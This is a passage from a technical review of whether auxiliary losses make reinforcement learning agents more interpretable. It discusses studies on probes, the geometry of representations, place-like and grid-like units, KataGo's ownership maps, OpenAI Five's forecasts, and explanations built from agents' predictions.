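Position in the mazes and the colours of remembered objects are better tests because the losses did not directly train the agent to predict them. However, some probed quantities are more closely related to the training targets than others. Loop closure labels are computed from the agent's position, so tracking position helps the agent predict them. Adding loop closure and a second depth head raised position accuracy by 9 points in Random Goal 2 but lowered it slightly in the other four mazes.

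Better agents also tend to be more decodable, whatever losses they trained on. The doubled training run in Random Goal 2 is one example, and Allchin found a clearer one. On the task with remainders modulo 3, an agent trained with a weaker algorithm, A2C, had a reward of 0.51 and a probe gap of 0.02. With five times as much training and no auxiliary loss, its reward rose to 0.95 and its gap to 0.34, close to the 0.36 achieved with the privileged loss. If an auxiliary loss speeds up learning, the agent trained with it will often be more decodable at a fixed point in training, even if the plain agent would reach the same representation later. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing agents with equal task scores, which is roughly possible with the results for CPC|A and SimCore.

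An agent's behaviour can also inflate the probe's score. A good player of mod 5 steers towards a remainder of 0, so some remainders become more common than others, which makes the remainder easier to predict. Allchin therefore repeated the probes on sequences of random digits. The probe of the ordinary mod 5 agent had achieved 0.48 of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common remainder, but it achieved 0.26 on the random digits. Similarly, when an agent follows a few fixed routes through a maze, its decoder has fewer places to tell apart.

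An agent can encode the state well and still play badly. In one of Allchin's tasks, the agent earns a reward if the sequence ends with 1000. The probe gap was 0.62, but the agent earned only 0.41 of the best achievable reward. The relevant state depends only on the last few digits, so a network that retains recent inputs will encode it whether or not the policy has learned to use it. Across nine tasks on which agents performed clearly below the optimum, the probe gap ranged from 0.03 to 0.65. Decoding the state does not show whether the agent will act on it, so Allchin also edited the activations and checked whether the actions changed.

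## Evidence from measured properties of the features

Researchers can also measure the features without choosing a quantity to decode, for instance by counting how many units are active at once. Most of these measurements describe the geometry of the representation, which can greatly affect learning without making it easier to tell what any single unit represents.

### 150 representations of one maze

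Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN agents in a maze of 15 by 15 cells. The agent sees an image that shows where it is but not where the goal is, and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. There were nine options for the auxiliary task, one of which was to have none. The others were:

- reconstructing the input image
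- predicting the next representation
- predicting the discounted sum of future representations, called successor features
- predicting the next reward
- predicting the agent's coordinates
- learning the value function for an extra goal at the centre of the maze
- learning value functions for five extra goals, at the corners and the centre
- ATC, a contrastive loss that matches randomly shifted images from nearby moments

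They combined each option with three versions of the layer that produces the representation. One version used 32 ReLU units and another used 640. The third used the fuzzy tiling activation (FTA), which computes 32 numbers and divides the range of each into 20 bins. The bin that contains the number outputs 1, close neighbours may output a smaller value, and the rest output 0. This produces 640 features, few of which are active at once.

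Three more bin widths for FTA without an auxiliary task brought the total to 30 designs, and five runs of each produced 150 representations. Once an agent could reliably reach its goal, Wang and colleagues froze its representation and trained only a new value network on each of 173 goal locations, for 25,950 combinations. They counted a transfer as successful if the new network learned faster than an agent that started from scratch.

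### The six properties

Wang and colleagues measured most of the properties on 1,000 steps of random behaviour. Let $\phi_i$ be the feature vector of state $i$ and $V_i$ its highest action value. The distances between two states are then

$$d^V_{ij} = |V_i - V_j|, \qquad d^\phi_{ij} = \lVert \phi_i - \phi_j \rVert$$

Complexity reduction is high if the value changes only gradually as the features change, which leaves the value network with a simpler function to learn:

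$$1 - \frac{L}{L_{max}}, \qquad L = \text{average over pairs of } \frac{d^V_{ij}}{d^\phi_{ij}}$$

$L_{max}$ is the largest $L$ among all the representations.

Dynamics awareness is high if the features of a state are closer to those of the next state, $\phi'_i$, than to those of a random state, $\phi_{r(i)}$:

$$\frac{\sum_i \lVert \phi_i - \phi_{r(i)} \rVert - \sum_i \lVert \phi_i - \phi'_i \rVert}{\sum_i \lVert \phi_i - \phi_{r(i)} \rVert}$$

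If the average distance is 1 to the next state and 4 to a random state, dynamics awareness is 0.75.

Diversity is high if the representation distinguishes states that have similar values:

$$1 - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} \min\left(\frac{d^V_{ij}/\max d^V}{d^\phi_{ij}/\max d^\phi + 0.01},\ 1\right)$$

If the values of two states differ by 10% of the maximum and their features differ by 50% of the maximum, the ratio is about 0.2. If their features also differ by only 10%, the ratio is about 0.9, which suggests that the representation is specialised to this one value function.

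Orthogonality is high if different states have feature vectors at right angles, so that (with a linear head) an update for one state does not alter the estimate for another:

$$1 - \text{average over pairs of } \frac{|\phi_i \cdot \phi_j|}{\lVert\phi_i\rVert\,\lVert\phi_j\rVert}$$

Sparsity is the share of the $d$ features that are zero, averaged over states:

$$\frac{1}{dN}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{d} \mathbb{1}(\phi_{i,k} = 0)$$

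Non-interference is high if learning about some states does little damage to the estimates for others. Let $e_i(\theta)$ be the squared temporal-difference error on step $i$ for a network with weights $\theta$. Every 64 updates, Wang and colleagues calculated the average change in error:

$$I_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(e_i(\theta_{t+1}) - e_i(\theta_t)\big), \qquad \text{non-interference} = 1 - \frac{I}{I_{max}}$$

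Here $I$ summarises the worst tenth of these changes, and $I_{max}$ is the largest $I$ in the study.

### The activation function mattered more than the auxiliary task

Representations with FTA transferred consistently, with or without an auxiliary task. A ReLU representation without an auxiliary task did worse than learning from scratch, while the best ReLU representations, which came from the five-goal task, did better. Many ReLU representations transferred better than FTA to goals near the original one, but did much worse than learning from scratch on distant goals. Changing the activation function had a larger effect than any auxiliary task. The number of features doesn't explain this, because ReLU with 640 units showed the same pattern as ReLU with 32.

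The auxiliary tasks had no consistent ranking. Successor features gave some of the best results with FTA and some of the worst with ReLU. Reconstruction and reward prediction were generally not useful. ATC worked well with ReLU, but randomly shifting the images without the contrastive loss worked about as well.

No representation transferred when the new value function was linear. The linear theories described earlier define the quality of a representation by what a linear head can compute from it, so they leave out much of what made these representations useful.

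The properties also differed more by activation function than by auxiliary task. Every FTA representation had higher complexity reduction and diversity than every ReLU representation. Within each activation function, the best representations had high complexity reduction, medium to high dynamics awareness, and medium orthogonality and sparsity, but never the highest or lowest value of any property. Among ReLU representations, sparsity had no clear relationship with transfer.

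These are correlations. Diversity and complexity reduction were also strongly correlated with each other, so they should not count as two separate findings. Complexity reduction also depends on the scale of the features. Doubling every activation halves $L$, even though the next layer could undo the change by halving its weights. Diversity does not depend on scale, so scale cannot be the whole difference between FTA and ReLU.

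Wang and colleagues report the properties separately for only one auxiliary task, the five-goal task, which helped ReLU and harmed FTA. The task raised dynamics awareness with ReLU and lowered it with FTA. It raised orthogonality from a very small value to a moderate one with ReLU, and to an extreme one with FTA. Non-interference did not change. They do not know why the effects differed. If one auxiliary loss can move the same property in opposite directions in two otherwise similar networks, we can't predict its effect on the features from the loss alone.

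The researchers also measured Rainbow agents that transferred between versions of three Atari games. Training reduced $L$ from a random network's 4.178 to 0.029 in Freeway, from 6.908 to 0.228 in Space Invaders, and from 6.034 to 0.229 in Breakout. Sparsity and orthogonality rose. Dynamics awareness rose in Freeway but fell in the other two games, so transfer evidently does not require high dynamics awareness. Rainbow's extra heads all contribute to its value estimates, so this experiment does not show what a separate auxiliary loss would do.

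Because some properties of a representation correlate with how well it transfers, training for those properties directly might improve transfer. Miahi (2022), in *Feature Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed two auxiliary losses to do this. Both target orthogonality, and one also targets dynamics awareness while the other targets complexity reduction. In the maze, the resulting representations generalised as well as the best existing ones, but not better.

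### Which properties bear on interpretability

Wang and colleagues did not measure interpretability, and they say they do not know what the features their agents learned mean. Of the six properties, sparsity is the most relevant to interpretability because it is the only one that measures individual units. Complexity reduction, dynamics awareness and diversity use only distances between feature vectors, orthogonality uses only angles, and non-interference concerns errors in the output. As in the rotation argument, rotating the features mixes the units but changes none of these distances or angles.

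The three representations of two rooms from the rotation argument illustrate this:

| Version | First room | Second room | Orthogonality | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per room | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Constant and difference | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| Mixture | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 0.4 | 0 |

The first two versions have the same orthogonality, although only the first has a unit for each room. Wang and colleagues argue that orthogonality between states is equivalent to orthogonality between features, so that each feature captures distinct information. The equation behind this claim is correct, but its sums include the product of each feature with itself, so it does not guarantee that different features are orthogonal. For example, the states (2, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, and so are the two features. If we rotate both state vectors by 45 degrees, the states remain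 orthogonal but the features do not.

Sparsity is also a flawed measure, because a "dead" unit that outputs zero in every state raises the score without making the representation easier to interpret. If six of ten units are dead and the other four are always active, sparsity is 0.6. The sparsest representations in the study used ReLU, which can produce dead units, so this may have raised their scores. FTA's features have a clearer structure, since each one stands for a range of one of the 32 underlying numbers. But training determines what those numbers represent, and nobody checked whether a person could tell what they represent.

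### Disentanglement

Disentanglement, in which each factor has its own part of the representation, is closer than sparsity to what people usually mean by interpretability. *Representation Matters* (Wulfmeier, Byravan and colleagues, 2020) compared disentangled and entangled representations on tasks in which a simulated robot arm had to lift, stack or push blocks.

They trained the representations in advance on images from an agent that had learned to stack blocks, and then froze them. They classed three as disentangled:

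- MONet, which divides a scene into objects
- Transporter, which finds the coordinates of moving things
- a hand-designed method that locates patches of colour

The entangled ones included a variational autoencoder and a random projection of the image.

In one experiment, the representation replaced the image as the agent's input. Disentanglement made little difference for larger representations. When the representation had only two numbers, only the disentangled versions could solve the lifting task. But the researchers had picked the two numbers that mattered for the task, which they could do only because they knew what each number meant. This is a practical benefit of interpretable features, though it depends on a person choosing the numbers.

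In the other experiment, each number $z_k$ provided two auxiliary control tasks, maximising it and minimising it. Disentangled representations worked much better here. Maximising a number that represents one coordinate of a block teaches the robot to move that block, whereas a number that mixes several factors gives the robot an unclear goal.

Unlike those in UNREAL, the auxiliary policies in this experiment controlled the robot during training, so they could help by improving exploration. The agent took features from the simulator as input, and the representations used to define the auxiliary tasks stayed frozen. The results therefore show that disentangled features make better auxiliary tasks, but they don't show that training on such tasks makes features more disentangled.

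Researchers could test the second claim by training the same agent with and without an auxiliary loss and checking whether the loss reduces the number of units that encode each known factor. Such a comparison is hard to find in reinforcement learning. The rotation argument gives a reason to expect that the prediction target alone has no general effect on this number.

### Units that resemble place cells

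Some neurons in animal brains track things that people can name. A place cell in the hippocampus fires when the animal is in a particular location, and a head-direction cell fires when its head points in a particular direction. If an auxiliary loss produced similar units in an agent, that would be direct evidence of feature alignment. Interpreting such a result requires knowing where in the network the units are and which losses trained them.

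In *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain*, Fang and Stachenfeld (2023) trained a Q-learning agent to find a hidden reward in an 8 by 8 grid. An encoder turns the agent's image input into a representation $z$, which goes to a value network and a prediction network. With one-step prediction, the auxiliary loss trains the prediction network to estimate the next $z$, while a second term pushes the representations of random pairs of states apart.

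Units in the prediction network responded to small areas of the grid, as place cells do. On a circular track, these areas shifted slightly backwards with experience and gathered near the reward, as they do in rodents. Such units were much less common without the auxiliary loss.

The place-like units are in the prediction head, which the agent does not use to choose actions. The reinforcement learning loss affects this head only through the encoder. The comparison without the auxiliary loss is weak evidence because the head is then untrained. The comparison shows that a trained head has more place-like units than an untrained one, but not that the auxiliary loss gives the shared representation such units.

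Fang and Stachenfeld also measured the encoder, which both losses act on. When the representation had only ten units, the agent without auxiliary losses had more units that stayed inactive throughout the task, and it represented different states more similarly. The auxiliary losses therefore helped prevent collapse, and the predictive loss let the agent learn the task with a smaller representation. The benefit disappeared as the outcomes of actions became more random.

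Two further tests separated the effects of the losses on the encoder. When the researchers linked a unit's preferred location to a non-preferred one in a sequence, the unit's preferences shifted towards the new pairing, as they do in the visual cortex of monkeys, but only with the predictive loss. In a simulated corridor, slightly more units came to prefer the cue that signalled reward, and this preference disappeared when the researchers removed the value network. So reinforcement learning gradients did shape some units, towards reward rather than location.

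### Position and direction in a simulated water maze

*Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a more direct test. The Morris water maze is a standard experiment in which a rodent has to find a platform hidden under cloudy water. In the simulated version, the agent sees the colour and distance of the walls along 12 lines of sight, and a poster on the north wall is its only landmark.

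The researchers measured 16 units in the first layer after the recurrent layer, on the branch that leads to the policy. The auxiliary outputs were on the same branch, so both the reinforcement learning loss and the auxiliary loss shaped these units. Some auxiliary tasks required the network to output a number, such as the distance to the goal. Others required a category, such as which quarter of the maze the agent was in, which wall it was facing, or whether turning left or right would bring it to face a compass direction faster. Two other tasks only added small rewards for exploring or for being near the platform.

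To score how strongly a unit responded to location, the researchers made a map of its activity and subtracted the average, leaving a value $\tilde a_i$ at each point $i$. The score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i,j} e^{-d_{ij}/50}\, \tilde a_i \tilde a_j}{\sum_i \tilde a_i^2}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two points, and the upper sum includes only pairs on the same side of the average. For direction, they treated the activity at each heading as an arrow and averaged the arrows. A unit that responds only to north has a long average arrow, while one that responds equally to north and south has a short one.

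Classification tasks consistently raised location scores compared with having no auxiliary task, and predicting the quadrant raised them most. Every prediction task raised direction scores, especially the tasks about heading, but the added rewards did not. Agents with higher scores, particularly for direction, also tended to take more direct routes to the platform.

At first sight this is good evidence that auxiliary losses can align units with nameable quantities, but the measurement has a serious problem. The activity map at point $x_i$ is

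$$a_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} z_t\, e^{-d(x_i, y_t)/20}$$

where $z_t$ is the unit's activation and $y_t$ the agent's position at step $t$. The formula divides by the total number of steps, not by the time spent near $x_i$. A unit with constant activation would therefore produce a map of where the agent spent its time. The researchers acknowledge that the maps depend on the agents' routes, and circular paths are visible in some of them. The direction maps have the same problem. Auxiliary tasks changed the agents' routes, so some of the rise in the scores could reflect behaviour rather than the units.

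The location score also favours units that respond over large areas, so a unit active in half of the maze scores higher than one with a small, precise field like a typical place cell's. Many of the tasks also trained the agent to predict position or heading, so some increase in sensitivity to those quantities is unsurprising.

The same experiments also measured gradient conflict, which is rarely done. The cosine similarity between the auxiliary and reinforcement learning gradients was close to zero for all the prediction tasks and did not predict which tasks would help. The tasks with categorical targets slowed early learning but improved the final policies.

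### Grid-like units and the dispute over them

Grid cells are neurons that fire when an animal is at any of many locations arranged in a hexagonal pattern. In 2018, Banino and colleagues trained a recurrent network on path integration, which means tracking position by adding up one's own movements. The network received velocities and learned to predict the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. Some of its units developed grid-like activity patterns.

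The network's grid-like units are often cited as evidence that navigation produces brain-like features, but reward played no part in training that network. Such a network was later connected to a reinforcement learning agent, where it continued to learn from its own position targets. The result therefore concerns supervised learning with a carefully designed target. It does not show that an ordinary auxiliary loss will produce grid-like units in layers that the policy loss also trains.

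Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete argued in 2022 that the grid-like units depend on particular design choices. They trained many networks and found that most learned path integration but few developed grid-like units. The results depended heavily on how the targets encoded position, including the shape and width of the simulated place cells' responses.

Sorscher and colleagues replied that an earlier mathematical theory had predicted which designs would produce hexagonal patterns, and that the patterns appeared reliably with those designs. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that the patterns are flukes, but it also implies that learning to track position is not enough to produce them. Constraints such as non-negative activations and the form of the targets also matter, which fits the rotation argument.

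### What the I-maze plots can support

The I-maze plots described earlier, with four clusters for the plain agent and two for the agent with auxiliary losses, show the whole pattern of activity instead of single units. Mirowski and colleagues made them with t-SNE and coloured each point by the goal's location.

For every pair of activation vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, t-SNE computes how likely $x_i$ would be to pick $x_j$ as its neighbour:

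$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2}}$$

It then arranges points on a flat plot so that their neighbours match these probabilities as well as possible. The researcher chooses a setting that determines each $\sigma_i$, and so roughly how many neighbours count. The method preserves close neighbours much better than long distances, so the sizes of clusters and the gaps between them mean little.

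The plots support Mirowski and colleagues' explanation that the agent with auxiliary losses treats opposite arms alike, but they do not show that it no longer represents which arm holds the goal. Suppose one unit's activation is 0.5 when the goal is in one arm and −0.5 when it is in the opposite arm, while other units' activations vary by 10 as the agent moves. The two goal locations would fall in the same cluster, but a linear probe could still read the goal's location from that unit without error.

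The plots also cannot show feature alignment. Because t-SNE uses only the distances between activation vectors, rotating the features could thoroughly mix the units without changing the plot. The four clusters could therefore appear whether there is a unit for each goal or no unit that a person could label.

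## Evidence from the prediction heads' own outputs

A prediction head produces output that a person can inspect directly, such as a depth map or a forecast, while probes and feature measurements take extra work on a trained network. The simplest argument that this helps interpretability is that an accurate output shows the representation contains the predicted information. However, the output explains an action only if the agent uses the prediction to choose that action, and most agents with auxiliary tasks don't.

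### Depth maps and loop closures

In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski and colleagues show several of their maze agent's predicted depth maps next to the true ones. They give no accuracy figure for the maps and write that they "do not necessarily care" how good the predictions are, since they use the loss only to build the representation. The maps are also coarse. A person can see where a corridor opens out, but all the nearest surfaces fall into one depth band, so the maps do not show how close the agent is to a wall.

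Mirowski and colleagues measured how well an agent's prediction head detected loop closures. Over 100 episodes in the large random-goal maze, its F1 score was 0.83. This could mean that 83% of its detections were correct and it found 83% of the real loop closures, or that 95% of its detections were correct but it missed about a quarter of the real ones. On the one route they plotted, the false detections came when the agent was a few squares away from a real loop closure. The F1 score counts these near misses as full errors, so it may understate how useful the head is to a person.

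The best agent of this type took 17.9 seconds to find the goal in the same maze and then 18.4 seconds on average to return to it. Good loop closure detection is therefore not evidence that the agent remembers the way to the goal.

### Who will own each point on a Go board

In Go, two players place stones on a grid of up to 19 by 19 locations. At the end, each player scores one point for every location they occupy or surround, and the second player gets a bonus, typically 7.5 points. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, a program that learns by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead.

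KataGo also learns to predict who will own each point at the end of the game. Let $o(l,p)$ be 1 if player $p$ ends up owning point $l$, 0 if the opponent does, and 0.5 if they share it. With a prediction $\hat o$ and a board $b$ points wide, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{own} = -\frac{1.5}{b^2}\sum_{l}\sum_{p} o(l,p)\log \hat o(l,p)$$

The ownership target helps locate the network's errors. Suppose the network predicts that Black will own 185 of the 361 points and White 176, so that Black wins by 1.5 after White's 7.5-point bonus. If White then takes four of Black's points, the count is 181 to 180 and Black loses by 6.5. A network trained only on results would learn that Black lost but not where, whereas the ownership loss is large at exactly those four points.

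Wu tested this by training a version without the ownership target or the related final-score target. After about two days, its Elo rating was 1139, compared with 1329 for the full program. A 190-point gap means the stronger program should win about three games in four. The reduced version needed 1.65 times as much training as the full program to reach 1139, the largest slowdown from removing any of the six components tested. However, each version was apparently trained only once, and because both targets were removed together, the separate contribution of ownership is unknown. The predicted score also influences KataGo's moves, because the search favors a larger margin of victory as well as a higher chance of winning.

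The ownership head gives each point a number from −1 (the opponent's) to 1 (the current player's), which people can read as a map of the board. If the points under a group of stones change from 0.9 to −0.8 after a move, the network predicts that the player will lose that group. Numbers near 0 can mean either that the players will share the point or that each is equally likely to win it. Wu included an example map and wanted KataGo to be useful for analysing human games, but he did not test whether the maps help people understand the program's moves.

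*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which describes an attack on KataGo, notes that the program uses its ownership predictions only to speed up training, not in play. Still, the ownership map is more closely connected to KataGo's decisions than a typical auxiliary output is. The network computes the map and its estimate of winning from the same convolutional layer, followed by separate layers for each, and the estimate of winning guides the search. The map is therefore reasonable evidence of how the network evaluates a position, although the two outputs can disagree. A person could check for consistency by adding up the map, applying the bonus and comparing the total with the predicted score.

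### Forecasts from OpenAI Five

In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) used prediction heads to look for plans. OpenAI Five is an agent that plays Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five characters try to invade each other's base. An LSTM controls each character, and nothing in the agent's design explicitly represents a plan.

Raiman and colleagues attached small networks to the LSTM's hidden state and trained them to predict future events, such as the character helping to destroy a particular building. If $x_t$ is 1 when the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise, the label is

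$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\, x_t), \qquad \gamma = 1 - \tfrac{1}{900}$$

The agent takes about 7.5 steps per second, so a building that will fall in one minute has a label of about 0.6. The training data came in 34-second pieces, and the outcome often came after a piece ended. When it did, the predictor's own estimate at the end of the piece supplied the label, much as a value estimate completes an n-step return.

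The predictors often predicted attacks 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In a match against the world champions, OG, they forecast an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy those towers. In the next game, the forecast of an attack on a tower disappeared when an opponent arrived to defend it. Some forecasts were wrong. One character escaped its attackers after the predictor had forecast its death.

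How to interpret these forecasts depends on whether the predictors' errors also trained the LSTM. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a longer account of the agent, reports that a stop-gradient kept every predictor's errors from reaching the LSTM, except those of the win-probability predictor, which were given a very small weight.

Most of these predictors are therefore probes rather than auxiliary tasks, and the information they use must have been in the LSTM almost entirely because of reinforcement learning. This makes the result better evidence of what OpenAI Five learned from playing, but not evidence that an auxiliary loss makes an agent's plans easier to read. It suggests that people can get readable forecasts without an auxiliary loss.

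Whether the forecasts reveal plans is less clear. The same method also predicted which of the agent's own buildings the enemy would destroy, which OpenAI Five did not plan, and these predictions kept improving throughout training. An experienced spectator can also often tell that a group of characters walking towards a tower will attack it. A more convincing test would compare these predictors with ones given the game state but not the LSTM's hidden state. If the hidden state improved forecasts of the agent's own attacks much more than forecasts of the enemy's, that would be better evidence of a plan.

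### Why a correct output may not explain the action

If a maze agent's predicted depth map shows an opening on the left and the agent turns left, the opening may not be the reason. Like the toy agent that ignored its own position, it might be responding to something else, such as a poster that usually hangs near the goal. The depth prediction head also has its own hidden units, so it may extract information from the representation that the policy never extracts.

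Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, make the same objection to explaining an agent's preference with separate predictions, because the agent may not use them. Researchers can test for this by editing the activations and checking whether the action changes, or they can design the agent so that its predictions determine its actions.

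OpenAI Five did this for two kinds of decision that the LSTM did not make. Hand-written rules used each character's predicted wealth rank to decide who would buy items that the whole team needs. Before the game, a drafting program used the predicted probability of winning to choose the best characters, assuming that the opponents would make their best replies. When OpenAI Five played OG, OG's first pick raised OpenAI Five's predicted probability of winning from 52.8% to 65.1%. The predictions are part of the explanation for these choices, because changing a prediction could change the choice.

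### Acting on predicted measurements

Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2016), in *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future*, built an entire Doom agent on this principle. In its battle tasks, the agent receives the image and three measurements: its ammunition, its health and the number of monsters it has killed. For every possible action, it predicts how much each measurement will have changed after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps. If $\hat f_a$ contains the predictions for action $a$ and $g$ contains the weights that define the goal, the agent chooses

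$$a^* = \arg\max_a\; g^\top \hat f_a$$

The usual weights were 0.5 for ammunition, 0.5 for health and 1 for kills. The agent learns only from the squared errors of its predictions, without a separate reward or policy loss, so prediction is its main task rather than an auxiliary one.

This design did not reduce performance compared with the standard agents of the time. The table shows averages over three training runs.

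| Task and measure | DQN | A3C | Acting on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple room, final health | 89.1 | 97.5 | 97.7 |
| Maze with poison, final health | 25.4 | 59.3 | 84.1 |
| Battle in a simple maze, kills | 1.2 | 5.6 | 33.5 |
| Battle in a complex maze, kills | 0.4 | 6.7 | 16.5 |

The agent also won a 2016 Doom competition, beating the runner-up, Lample and Chaplot's agent with the enemy detector, by more than 50%. Predicting several named quantities helped the agent perform better. In battles with varied wall textures, it averaged 22.6 kills when it predicted all three measurements and 10.3 when it predicted only kills.

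A person can explain any single choice by multiplying the predictions by the weights. Predicting how the agent will behave over a whole game is harder. Dosovitskiy and Koltun took an agent trained with the usual weights and changed them to count only kills. Its average fell from 33.6 kills to 11.5. When they changed the weights to count only health, its final health fell from 97.0 to 2.7. A person predicting its behaviour from the weights would have expected kills to rise in the first case and health to rise in the second.

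Part of the reason is that the agent had never trained with those weights. But agents trained with random weights between 0 and 1 also got fewer kills when they valued only kills (20.6) than with the usual weights (31.5), though the gap was smaller. The short horizon may explain the rest. The furthest prediction is less than four seconds ahead, so an agent that values only kills has no reason to collect ammunition that it will need in ten seconds. How the network computes its predictions from the image also remains unclear.

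### Action values computed from named predictions

Lin and colleagues' method, embedded self-prediction, keeps the reward and Q-learning but makes every action value pass through predictions with names. The designer chooses features such as fuel use or a safe landing. For each action, one network predicts how much of each feature will accumulate if the agent takes that action and then follows its own policy. These are general value functions, as in Horde. A second network, the combiner $C$, turns them into an action value:

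$$\hat Q(s,a) = C\big(\hat Q_F(s,a)\big)$$

The combiner learns from reward with the predictions held fixed, while the prediction network learns only from the features. This separation is important for interpretation because if errors about reward could also change the predictions, the number labelled "fuel" might gradually come to encode something else useful for estimating value.

In an invented example with a linear combiner, a spacecraft is descending fast, and the agent compares firing the main engine with doing nothing.

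| Prediction | Main engine | Do nothing | Weight | Contribution to the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a safe landing | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | +4 |
| Landing speed | 1 | 2 | −2 | +2 |
| Fuel used | 6 | 2 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Distance from the target | 3 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

The action values are 1 for firing the engine and −2 for doing nothing, and the contributions add up to the difference of 3. Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if its contributions add up to the difference in action values. They also shorten the explanation to the smallest set of positive contributions that outweighs all the negative ones. Here the chance of a safe landing is enough on its own, because it contributes 4 and the negative contributions total −3.

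If the combiner is nonlinear, a feature has no single weight. Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients, which average the combiner's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line between the two sets of predictions $x_b$ and $x_a$:

$$\theta_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial x_i}\big(x_b + \alpha(x_a - x_b)\big)\, d\alpha$$

Suppose $C$ multiplies the chance of landing by the fuel left, and the preferred action raises the chance of landing from 0.5 to 0.9 and the fuel from 4 to 6. The value then rises by 3.4, from 2 to 5.4. The average sensitivities are 5 for landing and 0.7 for fuel, so landing contributes 5 × 0.4 = 2 and fuel contributes 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, which add up to 3.4. If we instead changed the chance of landing first and the fuel second, the contributions would be 1.6 and 1.8. These also add up to 3.4, but they make fuel the more important factor. Soundness therefore guarantees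 that the contributions add up to the total change, but how the total is divided depends partly on the method.

### What the named predictions cost and what they revealed

Lin and colleagues compared their agent with DQN in three environments, with ten seeds each. In Lunar Lander and Cart Pole, two simple control tasks, the two agents learned at about the same speed and reached about the same final performance. The third environment was Tug of War, a strategy game they built in StarCraft II. With 17 features, their agent won nearly 100% of its games against its training opponent and learned more steadily than DQN. An ordinary network with the same 17-number bottleneck but no named predictions consistently failed to learn.

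These tests showed no measurable loss of performance. The drawback is that someone has to choose the features, which must cover everything relevant to the reward. An agent could learn with a single feature equal to the reward, but that feature would explain nothing. All three environments also provide convenient state variables, and suitable features would probably be harder to find for an agent that sees only images.

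The explanations exposed some mistakes. In Cart Pole, the agent has to balance a pole on a cart without leaving the track. Near the right edge, the agent pushed left, and the explanation gave the edge as the reason. In the mirror image of that state, near the left edge, it also pushed left, toward the edge. The explanation showed that the agent was giving too much weight to the pole's angle and too little to the edge. Lin and colleagues suggest that the agent had rarely experienced such states in training.

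In Tug of War, the agent lost to an unfamiliar opponent because it barely defended its lower base, even though it could afford to. The explanation showed that the agent expected a stronger defence to help, but that the damage it expected to do to the enemy in the upper lane outweighed this. Its training opponent had probably never beaten it with such an attack. The explanation correctly described how the agent reached a bad decision, which is what someone looking for faults needs.

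Lin and colleagues interpreted these selected cases themselves and name user studies as future work. Such studies might not find the explanations helpful. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) found that contrastive explanations of an agent were often less effective than complete explanations of the same size or smaller. They compared whole policies rather than single actions, so the finding may not carry over to Lin and colleagues' method.

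### Descriptions of the state in words

In *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) made the auxiliary target readable by writing it in English. They trained agents in a grid world to predict a five-line description of their situation. The description gives the agent's position and direction, the goal, the current subgoal, the last action and whether it brought the agent closer, and what the agent is carrying. Several of these are privileged targets, because the agent sees only a 5 by 5 patch of the grid and is never told the goal or the rules.

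The description has a fixed template of $L = 90$ tokens (words and symbols), of which only 24 vary. A head reads the agent's hidden state $h_t$ and gives a probability for each correct token $y_{t,\ell}$. The loss, which has a weight of 1, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{text} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \log p(y_{t,\ell}\,|\,h_t)$$

A head that learned only the template's fixed words would get 73% of the tokens right, so high accuracy could be weak evidence that a head learned anything more.

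Nasir and colleagues compared this agent with one trained by PPO alone on 60 tasks, using ten seeds. The two did about equally well on the 15 easiest tasks. In 15 tasks where the agent first had to make the goal object and then reach or hold it, the agent with descriptions always did better, often by a wide margin. It also did better on 40% of 15 harder tasks. Neither agent solved the rest of those or any of the 15 hardest tasks.

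When parts of the description were removed on one of the tasks, an agent that predicted only its goal and subgoal did much worse than one that predicted the full description, while an agent that predicted only its position and last action did well. The goal and subgoal are the lines a person would most want to read, but they helped less than the position and last action. The agents seem to have trained on one task at a time. If so, the goal line never changed during training, and a head could memorise it.

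Probes gave more encouraging results. They recovered whether the target object was in view much more easily from the agent with descriptions than from the PPO agent, although the descriptions never state this. They also recovered the current stage of the task more easily, but that is close to the subgoal the head was trained to predict. The PPO agent performed much worse on many tasks, so some of the difference may come from its failure to learn them.

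Nasir and colleagues claim that the text provides "a readable account of what the agent believes at every step", but they did not test the text as an explanation. They don't report how often the varying words are correct, whether the text helps people predict the agent's actions, or whether the actions depend on the information in the text. They also state that auxiliary heads do not affect how an agent acts after training, so the objection to depth maps also applies to these sentences.

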